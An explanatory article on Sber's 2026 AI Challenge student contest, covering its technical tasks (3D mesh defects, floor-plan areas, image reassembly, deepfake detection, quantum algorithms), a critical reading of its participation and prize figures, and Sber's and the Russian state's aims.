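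Contestants can also combine pictures and geometry. Alexander Smirnov's team worked with computer-aided design objects at an earlier AI Challenge, the first open to university students and probably held in 2025. Smirnov told ITMO News, the news service of a St Petersburg university, that their main advantage was an encoder that processed each object as images and as a point cloud at the same time. An encoder is a network that turns its input into a list of numbers for later steps to use. The task was different, but the same reasoning applies here, since a crack in the texture is visible only in the pictures and a flipped triangle is easiest to find in the geometry.

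A detector also needs many broken meshes to learn from, and people label them slowly. Damaging good meshes on purpose is a shortcut. *Noisemaker 3D* (Машуров, Латонов and colleagues, 2025) presents a library that can shift a mesh's points or corrupt the way its surface connects. The library is meant to help train programs that clean up noisy meshes.

Artificial damage provides labels without manual labelling, but it may differ from real damage. Машуров and colleagues compared their shifted points with the noise in real scanned objects, a check worth making whenever this method is used. The method also risks data leakage. If the program that adds the damage saves the points in a different order from the original files, a network can learn to recognise the order and ignore the damage.

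### DINOv2 and ensembles

Kirill Korenkov, the newcomer to 3D who won first place in this task, did not tell Metro which models he had combined or whether DINOv2 was one of them. DINOv2 and such combinations, called ensembles, are both common tools.

DINOv2 is an image network that Meta released in 2023 after training it on 142 million unlabeled pictures. The training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher, which receive different cut-outs of the same picture. Training adjusts the student until its output matches the teacher's, while the teacher's settings slowly follow an average of the student's. The student also receives pictures with some patches covered and has to match the teacher's output for those patches. Because the network has to produce similar numbers for different views of the same thing, it ends up representing shapes, materials and parts of objects.

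DINOv2 divides a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. The smallest version outputs 384 numbers for each patch and another 384 for the whole picture. A contestant can leave the network unchanged and train only a small classifier on these numbers. That takes little computing power and works with far fewer labelled examples than training a large network from scratch.

The contestant still has to combine the results from the 12 pictures of each mesh. Suppose a defect is visible from only one side, so one picture gets a defect score of 0.9 and the other eleven get 0.1. The average is 0.17, which looks harmless. Taking the highest score, 0.9, finds the defect but makes false alarms more common. If each picture of a good mesh independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in 12 pictures is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%.

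DINOv2 also has a possible weakness for this job. It is trained to give similar outputs for different cut-outs of a picture, so it may lose small details such as a hairline crack. Its numbers for individual patches keep more detail than those for the whole picture.

An ensemble is a group of models whose answers are combined, often by averaging or voting. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The majority is right if all three are right (0.8³ = 0.512) or if exactly two are (3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.384), for a total of about 90%. If all three make the same mistakes, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single model.

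Real ensembles fall somewhere in between. Adding a weaker model that works differently usually helps more than adding a near-copy of the best one. Here, a model that uses pictures and one that uses geometry would be an obvious pair. Ensembles are popular in contests because a small gain in score can move an entry up several places. A company may prefer the single best model, since running five models costs about five times as much.

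### Checking the size of a flat

DOM.RF Technologies wanted to check property listings automatically. A listing has a picture of the floor plan and a form with the flat's details, and the two may not match. According to АПИ-Урал, entrants had to train an AI system to work out the flat's area from the plan and compare it with the figure in the listing. Sber promised that this would spare moderators manual work and make processing several times faster.

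Suppose a plan shows rooms of 18.2, 14.6, 9.3, 4.1 and 8.5 square metres, which add up to 54.7, but the listing gives 57.4. Most likely somebody swapped two digits, though the difference could also come from a loggia, a balcony set into the building. Russian developers usually count half of a loggia's area when they sell flats still under construction, and half of a 5.4-square-metre loggia is the missing 2.7. The program can find the mismatch, but a person may have to work out the reason.

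Dmitry Chekhlov, the third-time entrant from Novosibirsk, told Фонтанка.ру that his algorithm had to find the flat's total area in a picture and distinguish it from the other numbers there. This suggests that most of the plans showed the total, so entrants may not have needed to add up the areas of the rooms.

Such a program typically has two steps. Text-recognition software first finds every number in the picture and its position, and the program then chooses the right one. Choosing the largest fails when the plan also shows the flat's number, 112, or the length of a wall in millimetres, 3450. Russian plans often also show the living area, which covers only the living rooms and bedrooms. If the two largest rooms in the example are the ones that count, the living area is 32.8, which is also a plausible total area for a flat.

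A contestant can train a classifier to pick out the total area, using clues such as the words next to a number, the size of its digits and its place on the page. The program can also add up the room areas. If they come to 54.7 and one of the numbers is 54.7, that number is almost certainly the total. The program should allow a small difference between the two, because rounding five room areas to one decimal place can shift their sum by up to 0.25.

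Adding up room areas is less reliable as the only method. If the program reads each number correctly 99% of the time, it reads all five rooms correctly 95% of the time. A faint decimal comma can make it read 18,2 as 182. The program has to add up the room areas when a plan gives no total. If the plan has no room areas either, the program has to measure the drawing, which works only if it can find the scale.

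Language models that accept pictures can now do the whole job from a written instruction. DOM.RF would then need to consider the cost per listing and how often the model outputs a number that isn't on the plan. Comparing the model's answer with the text-recognition output would catch many of these errors.

### Putting a picture back together

Central University asked school pupils to build a system that assembles a picture from fragments and removes distortions. The announcement doesn't specify the size of the fragments or the type of distortion. Assembling the picture is a jigsaw puzzle, probably with square pieces, whose shapes don't show where they fit.

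The pieces of a picture cut into a 4 by 4 grid can be ordered in about 21 trillion ways (16 × 15 × 14 × … × 1), because the first position can hold any of 16 pieces, the second any of the remaining 15, and so on. Trying every order and keeping the one that looks best would take a computer 242 days for a single picture, at a million orders per second. If the pieces may also be rotated, each has four possible orientations, which multiplies the number of arrangements by about 4 billion.

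Matching the edges is much faster. In most pictures, neighbouring pixels have similar colours, so the pixels along the right edge of one piece should resemble those along the left edge of the piece next to it. Here are four pixels from each of three edges, with brightness from 0 for black to 255 for white:

| Edge | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum of squared differences from A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
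| Right edge of A | 200 | 180 | 90 | 40 | |
| Left edge of B | 198 | 183 | 88 | 42 | 21 |
| Left edge of C | 120 | 125 | 130 | 128 | 18,769 |

B fits next to A far better than C does. If no piece is rotated, the program must make 16 × 15 = 240 comparisons for left and right neighbours and another 240 for upper and lower ones, which takes a fraction of a second.

The program then has to turn the 480 scores into one arrangement. It can start with pairs of pieces that are each other's best match, since these are rarely wrong, and add further pieces around them. A greedy program always takes the best next piece and never goes back, so it may misplace a piece early on and build the rest of the picture around the mistake. It is safer to keep, say, the thousand best partial arrangements at each step, which still means checking only a tiny fraction of the 21 trillion possible arrangements.

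Edge matching fails where many edges look the same. Six pieces of clear blue sky fit together in any order, and pieces of a wall with identical windows are nearly as hard to place. A neural network can help by using what the pieces show. For example, paler sky usually belongs nearer the horizon.

Scratches and blur on the edges make the pieces harder to compare, so repairing them first would help. But a program needs the surrounding picture to fill in a missing corner, so that repair has to wait until the pieces are assembled. A contestant could clean up the noise, assemble the pieces and then fill the gaps, perhaps repeating these steps.

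People usually train a repair network on good pictures that they have damaged themselves, so that every example comes with the right answer. The method resembles the artificial damage to meshes and has the same weakness, since a network trained only on blurred pictures may do badly on scratched ones.

If the organisers use the mean squared error, entrants can also score higher by producing grey smudges where the network is unsure, although most people would prefer a sharp picture. Suppose a missing pixel was either black (0) or white (255), with equal probability. A guess of black is right half the time and has an average error of 0.5 × 255² ≈ 32,513. A guess of middle grey is always wrong, but its average error is only 127.5² ≈ 16,256.

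### Finding changes made with AI

MWS AI and VisionLabs wanted a system that detects AI changes to images, from large to barely noticeable, to help prevent deepfake fraud. A deepfake is a fake picture, video or recording made with AI to look or sound real. For example, a fraudster might replace the face in a photograph of a passport.

An edit that looks perfect can still leave traces in the pixels. A camera's sensor adds a faint pattern of noise to the whole photograph, and an edited area may lack it. Many image generators build up a picture from a smaller one, which can leave a regular grid too faint to see. The usual way to detect edits is to train a neural network on many real and altered images so that it learns to find such traces.

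Detectors can easily miss small edits. An altered area of 64 by 64 pixels makes up 0.4% of a 1,024 by 1,024 image. If the detector first shrinks the image to 224 by 224, the edit shrinks to 14 by 14 pixels and its faint traces may disappear. Detectors can instead examine the image in pieces at full size and map the suspicious areas.

Several recent contests also require such maps. IJCAI's *Competitions* (2026), a list of contests at one of the main AI conferences, includes a deepfake challenge in which entrants must also locate the altered areas and explain the evidence. Its organisers complain that in most earlier competitions, entrants only had to judge whether a whole image was fake. A map is also more useful to a bank employee, who can look at the marked area and disagree. The AI Challenge descriptions do not specify whether the students had to produce one.

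The hardest part is detecting pictures from new generators. A detector trained on pictures from generator A learns whatever most easily separates them from real photographs, for example A's particular grid. If generator B leaves no such grid, the detector classifies B's pictures as real. More training on A does not help, and may even make the detector rely more on the grid. New generators appear every few months, so a detector installed this year will soon get pictures unlike any in its training data.

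The training data can also contain accidental differences between real and fake images. If all the real photographs are compressed JPEGs and all the fakes are in another format, the detector can learn to recognise compression. It then fails on fakes sent through a messaging app that compresses them. Compression and resizing also remove many genuine traces, so contestants often compress and resize their training images at random to keep the detector from relying on the most fragile ones.

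A contestant can measure how serious the problem is by training the detector on fakes from all but one generator and testing it on fakes from the one left out. With five generators, the contestant does this five times, leaving out a different one each time. A detector might reach 97% on new pictures from the generators it was trained on and 70% on pictures from the one left out. The second figure is a better guide to real use. If the organisers of the AI Challenge took the hidden test set from the same generators as the training data, the leaderboard would have favoured detectors that did well on familiar generators.

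Another contest on IJCAI's list, the FREUID Challenge, deals with forged identity documents and seems designed with this in mind. It includes unusual types of documents to test whether detectors generalise. Some forgeries have been printed and photographed again, which destroys many digital traces. The contest has a public leaderboard for validation, but the final ranking uses a private test set.

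One of FREUID's metrics is the share of forgeries a detector accepts when its threshold is set to wrongly reject 1% of genuine documents. Because genuine documents are far more common than forgeries, more than half of the rejected documents can be genuine. For example, if a bank receives 100,000 genuine documents and 1,000 forgeries, and the detector accepts 20% of the forgeries, it rejects 1,000 genuine documents and 800 forged ones. The bank would therefore need a second check before accusing anyone.

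### Speeding up quantum algorithms

The Russian Quantum Center asked students to create a model that helps quantum algorithms run faster and makes computation on complex problems more efficient. The announcement describes this task only vaguely.

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1 rather than one or the other. A quantum algorithm is a series of operations on qubits, followed by a measurement. For some problems, quantum algorithms need far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer.

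Fewer operations also mean fewer errors, which are a serious problem on current machines. If each operation works 99.9% of the time, a series of 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error. Cutting the series to 500 raises that chance to 61%.

A model could find a shorter series of operations that does the same job, or predict good starting settings for algorithms that otherwise need many trial runs to find them. Both would fit the description, but they would require quite different data and metrics. It is unclear whether the students' models ran alongside a real quantum computer or only a simulation of one on ordinary hardware. Such simulations become very slow beyond a few dozen qubits.

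## Who took part, who won, and what do the figures mean?

According to Sber, 16,000 school and university students from 95 countries took part in 2026 and uploaded more than 44,000 solutions. About 9,000 of the students were from Russia and 7,000 from elsewhere. These figures come from the release that Metro printed. The AI Alliance published similar figures for 2025.

| | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
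| Participants | 10,000 | 16,000 | +60% |
| Countries | 75 | 95 | +27% |
| Submissions | 30,000 | 44,000 | +47% |
| Submissions per participant | 3.0 | 2.75 | −8% |
| Winning teams | 12 | 12 | none |
| Winning individuals | 18 | 16 | −11% |

In the reported figures, the number of participants grew faster than the number of submissions. This might be because the newcomers were less committed, or only because the figures are heavily rounded. Astana Hub puts the 2025 total at more than 10,000 participants. If there were 10,900, participants and submissions both grew by 47%, and submissions per participant stayed at 2.75.

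### What counts as a participant?

Sber's releases do not define "participant", but the word most likely means anyone who registered. The best evidence is that several outlets described the same running total in different terms in late summer. *Все флаги в гости. Конкурс AI Challenge заинтересовал молодёжь из 75 стран* (Осипов, 2026) reported on 26 August that more than 10,000 students from 75 countries had registered. Five days later, *Петербургские школьники и студенты присоединились к международному конкурсу по искусственному интеллекту* (Piter.TV, 2026) reported that more than 10,000 were already taking part and that over 5,500 applications had come from Russia. Фонтанка.ру repeated both numbers on 3 September. Sber could have used a stricter definition for the final total, but that would normally have lowered the count, and the total rose by 6,000.

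Those 6,000 people must have joined within 20 days, since registration closed on 15 September. That is about 300 people a day, compared with an average of about 110 a day from the opening announcement on 26 May to 26 August. Registrations normally rise before a deadline, and the Russian school year begins on 1 September, when teachers can tell whole classes about a contest. But foreign registrations also rose sharply. Between the end of August and the final count, the foreign total grew from about 4,500 to 7,000, or 56%, while the Russian total grew from about 5,500 to 9,000, or 64%.

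The main stage ended on 17 September, so more than a third of all participants had about three weeks or less to complete both the qualifying tasks and their chosen task. Some surely managed it. Others may have registered because a teacher asked them to and never opened the data, but they still count as participants.

The August figures, 10,000 participants and 75 countries, are also the same as the final figures for 2025. This may be a coincidence, or somebody may have filled a gap with the previous year's number of countries. The separate figure for Russian applications suggests that at least the 10,000 was a new count.

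### How many people submitted something?

Sber has not published how many participants uploaded at least one solution or how many reached the final. Neither figure can be worked out from the 44,000 submissions. If active entrants uploaded 40 solutions each, there would have been 1,100 of them, and the other 14,900 participants would have uploaded nothing. If they uploaded ten each, there would have been 4,400. Both are plausible, given how many attempts past winners describe.

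It also isn't clear which uploads Sber counted. The AI Alliance's total for 2025 covered all stages of the contest, but АПИ-Урал describes the 2026 total as solutions to the ten tasks, which would exclude the qualifying tasks. If the 2026 total does include them, many participants can't have got far. For example, if there were three qualifying tasks, each needing one upload, and all 16,000 participants had solved them, those tasks alone would have produced 48,000 submissions, more than the reported total for the whole contest.

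If the total leaves them out, the average of 2.75 probably understates how much the teams did. A team of up to four people presumably uploads its solutions together, so one submission can represent the work of four participants.

Russia's national AI olympiad, a separate contest for school pupils and, since 2026, college students, shows how much participation figures can depend on what is counted. Агентство «Москва» (2026), in *Двое школьников из Москвы стали призерами Всероссийской олимпиады по ИИ*, reported a record 69,000 applications for the 2026 olympiad, while another published count for the same season is just over 36,000 competitors. The figures can both be right if only about half of the applications resulted in someone competing.

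At the olympiad's award ceremony, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that only 60 of almost 70,000 young people had reached the final, fewer than one in a thousand. That is true if all applications are counted, which gives a ratio of 1 in 1,150. Among the 36,000 people who competed, the ratio is 1 in 600, so including those who never competed makes the olympiad look almost twice as selective.

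If the same share of the AI Challenge's participants had competed, there would have been about 8,300 competitors. The real share may well be lower, because entrants have to write programs at home over several weeks and can easily give up without telling anyone. But this is a guess, and Sber could settle the question by releasing the actual number from its database.

Computer Weekly reported in 2021 that 50 teams would travel to Moscow for the first season's final, and quoted Marina Rakova of Sberbank as expecting 10,000 children to take part. The AI Alliance's total for 2025 was also 10,000, even though university students could enter by then. If the first season drew as many as she expected, nearly all the contest's growth came in 2026.

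### Ninety-five countries and eight cities

A country presumably needs only one registration to be on the list. If Russia is one of the 95, the other 94 averaged about 74 participants each. Осипов reported that India, Indonesia and Kazakhstan had the most registrations after Russia, so many of the others probably had only a few. The 20 countries that joined after 26 August may have added as few as 20 people in total.

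The announcements do not specify whether a participant's country is their country of residence or citizenship. This matters more now that the contest admits university students, because an Indian student at a university in Kazan could count towards either India or Russia.

Finalists can also come from far fewer countries than applicants. The national olympiad attracted applications from 63 countries, up from 26 the year before, but its 60 finalists came from only five: Russia, Kazakhstan, Armenia, Belarus and Cyprus. Sber has not released a list of the AI Challenge finalists' countries.

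The November release names 13 foreign countries as examples. They include all nine foreign countries in the AI Alliance's 2025 results, plus China, France, Germany and the Netherlands. Indonesia is not among them, though it was one of the three leading foreign countries in August.

The list of the most active Russian cities is stranger still:

| AI Alliance, November 2025 | Фонтанка.ру, September 2026 | Sber, November 2026 |
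|---|---|---|
| Moscow | Moscow | Moscow |
| St Petersburg | St Petersburg | St Petersburg |
| Novosibirsk | Novosibirsk | Novosibirsk |
| Yekaterinburg | Yekaterinburg | Yekaterinburg |
| Samara | Ufa | Samara |
| Kazan | Nizhny Novgorod | Kazan |
| Nizhny Novgorod | Tyumen | Nizhny Novgorod |
| Ufa | Kazan | Ufa |
| | Krasnodar | |
| | Chelyabinsk | |

The two November lists contain the same eight cities in the same order. The September list ranks cities by registrations in 2026, and Samara isn't in the top ten. The simplest explanation is that whoever wrote the 2026 release started from the 2025 text and forgot to update the cities. But Samara could also have gained unusually many registrations in the final two weeks, or "most active" could refer to something else, such as uploaded solutions.

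This suggests that nobody checked the smaller details very carefully, but it is not a reason to reject the main totals, which did change from year to year and fit together reasonably well.

### Girls, boys and a ten-year-old

Sber reports that there were twice as many girls as boys in the Beginners category. If this refers to everyone who registered, it is remarkable, since boys usually far outnumber girls in programming contests. Only two of the 60 finalists in the national AI olympiad, for example, were girls. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the olympiad finalists were mostly older and had passed a very tough selection, while registering for the AI Challenge takes a few minutes.

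The sentence could also refer to the winners. It directly follows one about the youngest winner, and the next sentence adds that "they" also made up most of the participants in the individual tracks, a phrase the release uses elsewhere for the 16 individual prizewinners. A two-to-one ratio among a few winners would mean very little. If there were six winning Beginners, for example, and girls and boys were equally likely to win, at least four of the six would be girls about a third of the time.

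It is also unclear whether "they" means the girls or the Beginners. If Beginners made up most of the individual participants, their two tasks would probably have drawn many submissions, but the three tasks with the most submissions were all for older entrants. Beginners may have uploaded less. The most natural reading is that girls were a majority both among registered Beginners and among all individual participants, but Sber has not published the numbers of girls and boys that would confirm this.

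The youngest winner was 10 years old. The release does not mention the child's country, task or place. A 10-year-old most likely entered as a Beginner, although the School Students category has no minimum age either.

### The prizewinners

The press coverage identifies four of the 28 winning entries.

| Place | Task | Category | Prizewinner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | defects in 3D models, set by Sber AI | University Students, individual | a student from St Petersburg, age not given |
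| 2nd | letters to officials, set by Rostelecom | Beginners | a 13-year-old from Verkhnyaya Salda |
| 3rd | users' complaints, set by VK | School Students, individual | a 17-year-old from Yekaterinburg |
| 3rd | floor plans, set by DOM.RF Technologies | School Students, format not given | a school pupil from Yekaterinburg, age not given |

The 13-year-old goes to school in Verkhnyaya Salda, a small industrial town in the Urals. According to АПИ-Урал, he had studied AI for about two years and taken specialised courses, and he would like to build robots that help people in everyday life. The 17-year-old said he chose VK's task because it seemed one of the most interesting in practical terms. АПИ-Урал reported almost nothing about the third pupil.

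The St Petersburg student told Metro that he became interested in AI in 2022. At first he only used neural networks, then he began trying different models and following the news. He had entered AI contests before, but none as large as this one, which attracted him because it is international and strong students take part. He wants to work in AI but does not yet have an idea for his own product.

В городе N mentions a fifth entrant, Ivan Kiselev, in an article about the awards. His team built a security agent, but the article doesn't give the team's place, so he may have won a prize or only reached the final.

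None of these people were complete beginners, whatever their category. The youngest had studied for two years, the St Petersburg student had entered contests before, and Kiselev works in the field. But five people are a poor sample, especially since Sber chose whom to quote.

All five are from Russia, but this too reflects the publicity more than the results. АПИ-Урал's information came from the press centre of Sberbank's Ural branch, which wrote about children from the Urals. Metro's example is from St Petersburg. If foreign entrants won in proportion to their share of the participants, they would have about 12 of the 28 winning entries, but the coverage identifies none. The 13-year-old mentioned meeting entrants from India and the Netherlands at the contest. Sber invited finalists to the ceremony, so these entrants may have been finalists, and perhaps prizewinners.

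### Second and third places are winners too

Russian school olympiads normally distinguish winners, who take the top award, from prizewinners, who rank just below them. In 2026, the national AI olympiad had three Russian winners and eight Russian prizewinners. Sber uses "winner" more loosely and includes entrants in second and third place, such as the three pupils from the Urals.

The totals confirm that Sber counts this way. Unless there were ties, at least ten of the 28 winning entries must have placed second or lower. Only eight of the ten tasks were open to teams, so with one first place per task, at most eight of the 12 winning teams and ten of the 16 winning individuals could have come first.

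If the organisers had awarded three prizes for every task in every available format, 24 teams and 30 individuals would have won, so they must have left many of these prizes unawarded. They have not said which.

The word "winner" is used just as loosely for past seasons. Фонтанка.ру calls Nika Smirnova a winner of the 2025 contest, while Piter.TV calls her a 2025 finalist. Both say her team took second place the year before. Фонтанка.ру adds that she bought a laptop with her prize money, which could have come from either season. An employer or university that reads "winner of the AI Challenge" would therefore need to ask which place the person took, in which category and whether in a team.

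The 12 winning teams, with two to four members each, had between 24 and 48 members in total. With the 16 individual winners, that makes 40 to 64 prizewinners, or between 1 in 400 and 1 in 250 of all participants. In 2025 the share was between 1 in 240 and 1 in 150, so a prize seems to have become harder to win. But if only 2,000 people uploaded anything in 2026, between 1 in 50 and 1 in 31 of them won a prize.

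### The prize money

The prize fund was 15.6 million rubles. In a July advertisement, АПИ-Урал gave the range of prizes in each category. Dollar amounts here use the approximate July 2026 rate of 78 rubles to the dollar.

| Category | Lowest prize | Highest prize |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 50,000 rubles ($640) | 100,000 rubles ($1,280) |
| School Students | 150,000 rubles ($1,920) | 1 million rubles ($12,800) |
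| University Students | 300,000 rubles ($3,850) | 1.5 million rubles ($19,200) |

If Sber paid out the whole fund, the 28 winning entries received an average of about 557,000 rubles each. No Beginner can have received close to that much. If six of the winners were Beginners, for instance, they received at most 600,000 rubles in total, leaving at least 15 million for the other 22 entries, an average of about 680,000 each.

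The largest prizes probably went to teams, which have to share them. Four students who split 1.5 million rubles equally get 375,000 each, not much more than the 300,000 that a single university student would receive for the lowest prize. This assumes that the published amounts are per team, which is fairly safe because per-member prizes for 12 teams could easily exceed the fund. Sber has not published the amounts individual winners received or confirmed that it paid out the full 15.6 million.

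The fund is worth $200,000 at 78 rubles to the dollar and about $192,000 at 81.41, the 7 August rate shown at the top of Профиль's *Школьники из РФ третий год подряд стали абсолютными чемпионами на Международной олимпиаде по ИИ* (2026). Astana Hub advertised the contest to entrants in Kazakhstan with a fund of "more than 140,000 US dollars". That is true but surprisingly low for an advertisement, as the fund would be worth $140,000 only at 111 rubles to the dollar. The organisers may have chosen a cautious figure in case the ruble fell, or the figure may be left over from an earlier season, like the list of cities.

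The fund has both risen and fallen as the contest has grown. In 2021 it was 10 million rubles, with 1 million for the winner in each of ten subjects. For a later season, when the Creative track was new, JBKlutse's *Sber is accepting entries for international children’s contest AI Challenge* lists 14 million rubles for 18 winning teams and 3 million for the individual tracks, a total of 17 million. The 2026 fund was 8% smaller in rubles, before adjusting for inflation, but slightly larger in dollars because the ruble had strengthened. The earlier fund was worth a little over $180,000, according to the release. By 2026 the number of winning teams had fallen from 18 to 12, and school pupils shared the fund with university students, who could win the largest prizes.

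## Why does Sber run the contest, and what does it offer entrants abroad?

Sber presents the contest as a way to develop talent, though its account of who benefits has varied. In 2021, Computer Weekly's *Russia's Sber launches international AI contest for children* listed the aims as popularising AI among young people and supporting outstanding talent worldwide. After the 2024 season, the Indian newspaper The Hans India quoted Alexander Vedyakhin, the Sberbank executive who usually speaks for the contest. He said it let children make a first contribution to technology "for the benefit of humanity", and that Sber was creating opportunities to train young professionals in Russia.

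In 2026 he talked mostly about Russia. In the Artificial Intelligence Alliance's May announcement, he called the contest a springboard for the participants and for the whole country. After the awards, in a statement that В городе N published on 1 December, he said the entrants would contribute to Russia's technological development. Nearly half of them lived in or came from other countries, so he was either thinking only of the Russians or hoping that some of the others would end up working for Russian companies.

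Vedyakhin also argues that working on real business problems helps students grow quickly as professionals and gain the skills that leading technology companies need. Those companies include Sber and its partners, so the contest may benefit them as well as the students.

### An internship as a prize

The clearest practical return for Sber is recruitment. Sber invited Nika Smirnova, the past winner who chose the cybersecurity task in 2026, to intern there after her win, and she was still working at the company in September 2026. Фонтанка.ру called the invitation her most valuable prize. Her first contest task came from Sber's education business, so the company had seen her work on one of its problems before it took her on.

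Sber recruits from other contests too. CNews' *Школьников, победивших на международной олимпиаде по информатике IOI, позвали работать в Сбербанк* (2026) reports that Sberbank invited four Russian school pupils to work there after they won two gold and two silver medals in August at the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest. Bank staff met them at the airport in Moscow with presents. The team had trained partly at SberUniversity, the bank's corporate university.

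Neither Sber nor the AI Alliance has published how many AI Challenge winners they have hired, and Smirnova is the only intern named in the coverage. Without that number, it is hard to judge the contest as a recruitment scheme. If Sber and its partners hired ten entrants a year, the 15.6-million-ruble prize fund would come to 1.56 million rubles, or about $20,000, per hire. If they hired only one, that hire would cost the full 15.6 million, and recruitment could hardly be the main reason for the contest. Neither figure includes the cost of staff, computing and the ceremony.

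Smirnova entered the 2026 contest while working for its organiser, which also raises a question of fairness. Sber employees can compete for AI Journey's separate prize for research papers, subject to a condition, but the public descriptions of the AI Challenge contain no rule for employees or interns.

### Free work on company problems?

Sber units set two of the ten tasks in 2026, on 3D models and on medical records, and both were among the three that attracted the most solutions. According to IT News Africa, the most popular task in 2023 was to analyse orders for materials to help a company prevent delivery disruptions. It drew more than 1,200 of the roughly 2,300 solutions that season.

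A company can learn from these solutions without using any of them directly. If 200 people try different methods on the same data, the company sees which ones work and roughly how good a result to expect from its own engineers. Turning a contest program into a product takes much more work, because somebody has to make it fast, secure and easy to maintain. A bank with thousands of developers probably doesn't need teenagers to write its software, but a cheap comparison of 200 methods could save it some time.

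The announcements are less clear about ownership. They do not specify whether entrants keep the rights to their programs, license them to the company that set the task or transfer them. Under Russia's Civil Code, the rights to a program first belong to its author. Unless the conditions of a public contest provide otherwise, the organiser gets only priority in negotiating a paid contract to use a prizewinning work. Contest rules often do provide otherwise, and entrants normally accept them when they register. Anyone who hopes to build a business on a solution should therefore read the intellectual property clause before uploading anything.

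Two winners from 2023, Makar Baderko and Semyon Yepanov, also helped the organisers by working on a new task for the next season for SberInvestments, the bank's investment business, according to Dagestan's Ministry of Education and Science. The task was to check data from the Moscow Exchange and predict price movements over the next hour, partly from news reports.

### Publicity for the bank and its products

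In 2024, entrants on the Creative track had to use AI services such as Sber's chatbot, GigaChat, and its image generator, Kandinsky, so hundreds or thousands of children learned to use Sber products through the contest. The 2026 tasks were less obviously connected to Sber's products.

Sber is more open about its commercial aims when it addresses professional developers. *Правила проведения конкурса «DeFi Hack 2024»*, Sberbank's rules for a blockchain programming contest, lists among the contest's purposes demonstrating the bank's blockchain platform, finding more partners and clients, and increasing the number of programs that run on the platform. The AI Challenge is for much younger people and may well have different priorities. Still, the DeFi Hack rules show that the bank regards contests as a form of marketing, and it pays for some articles about the AI Challenge as advertising.

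### A route to the Russian olympiad team

Winners also get a chance to prepare for the IOAI, the AI olympiad for national school teams. In May, the AI Alliance offered them a place in a programme that trains the Russian school team for 2027. By December, АПИ-Урал was describing it as a chance to go through selection for the team. Either way, winners would still have to compete for a place on the team.

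Few students can compete because IOAI's regulations (2025) allow each country one team of up to four, and the olympiad's board decides every year whether countries may send a second team. The 2027 olympiad will take place in Singapore from 4 to 10 July, according to IOAI's *Call For Tasks*.

Many AI Challenge winners cannot use the offer. IOAI contestants must be in secondary school or below and no older than 20, which rules out nearly everyone in the University Students category. The regulations allow countries to choose contestants through a multinational contest, but only if the contestants declare in advance which country they will represent. IOAI's 2025 contest rules also required them to live in that country. Under such a rule, a pupil in Delhi who won the AI Challenge could not join the Russian team and would have to qualify through India's selection.

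The training might still be useful to a foreign pupil, but the announcements do not say whether foreigners can attend. They also do not mention any AI Challenge winner who later won an IOAI medal.

### Is Russia the "absolute champion"?

CNews' *Школьная сборная России третий год подряд стала абсолютным чемпионом на Международной олимпиаде по искусственному интеллекту* (2026) reports that Russia won seven gold medals and one bronze at the 2026 IOAI in Kazakhstan, and calls the country the absolute champion for the third year in a row. The information came from Central University, which trains the team and also set the AI Challenge task on damaged pictures.

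The title is not official, at least for 2025 and probably not for 2026. The 2025 contest rules provide for individual medals, trophies for the three best individuals and trophies for the three best teams in a separate Team Challenge. They do not define a ranking of countries by medals. Newspapers and forum users can easily make one, and reports from Kazakhstan label such tables as unofficial:

| Year | Russian result | Status of the country ranking |
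|---|---|---|
| 2024 | first in the Scientific Round, as "Letovo" | official ranking of teams |
| 2025 | six golds, one silver, one bronze | unofficial medal table |
| 2026 | seven golds, one bronze | unofficial medal table |

El.kz's *Kazakh school students win 7 medals at International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence* reports that Russia won six golds in 2025, ahead of Kazakhstan, Poland, India and Vietnam with three each. A user on Codeforces, a forum for competitive programmers, reported that Russia also won a silver and a bronze. For 2026, DKNews.kz's *Kazakhstan Wins Eight Medals at IOAI 2026, Ranks 6th Overall* calls the standings unofficial and refers to the three best individual contestants as "absolute champions". CNews reports that a member of the Russian team came first overall, so one of the three was Russian.

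The first of the three titles is the most complicated, because IOAI's *2024 Results & awards* ranks teams but lists none called Russia among the leaders. Letovo, which shares its name with a private school near the edge of Moscow, won the Scientific Round with 99 points, ahead of Poland 1 with 76. It came tenth in the Practical Round, where teams used AI tools for a creative task, and first in a special award for exceptional performance. The regulations also list "team Letovo" among the founding countries and territories. Central University therefore counts Letovo as the national team to reach three titles in a row.

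According to DKNews.kz's *IOAI 2026*, the Team Challenge's teams mixed students from different countries by 2026, so even that event could not have produced a national champion.

None of this makes the medals less impressive. Under the 2025 rules, the organisers set the score for gold so that at least one contestant in twelve reached it. An average team of eight would win about 0.7 golds under that rule, and Russia won six and then seven. In 2026 it did so against 473 students from 108 countries, by the count in TÜBİTAK's *A Proud Achievement At The 3rd International Olympiad In Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from Turkey's state research agency. (Тетерин, writing for a Russian newspaper in *Третий год подряд. Школьная сборная России стала чемпионом олимпиады по ИИ* (2026), has 465 students from 105 countries.)

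The medals are evidence that Russia selects and trains its best school pupils very well. They are only weak evidence about the AI Challenge, which supplied at most a few candidates for the team.

### What the Russian state wants

Sber has close ties to the state. *Russian digital majors invite children from across the world to AI contest* (2021), an article from RUSSOFT, a Russian association of software companies, calls it a "state-controlled financial and digital giant". Russian digital, financial and oil companies launched the AI Alliance in 2019, the year Putin approved the first national AI strategy.

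The version of the strategy that Putin approved in February 2024 set a target of at least 15,500 university graduates in AI a year by 2030, up from about 3,000 in 2022. It also aimed for 80% of workers to have skills in using AI, up from 5% in 2022. A contest that attracts 9,000 young Russians fits this policy, although its announcements do not mention the strategy. By contrast, the rules of a Sber science prize state that the bank founded it with the president's strategy for scientific and technological development in mind.

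The AI Challenge can do little for the 2030 target, however, because most of its school-age entrants are too young. Egor Kulakov, the 13-year-old prizewinner, will finish school in 2030 if he stays until the end of grade 11, and would complete a four-year degree in 2034. Even a pupil now in the final year of school would graduate from university in 2031. Only the university students and those who left school in 2026 or earlier can count towards the target in time. The contest could therefore help the state meet its target mostly by attracting university students to AI, but entrants in that category already need a strong grasp of the subject.

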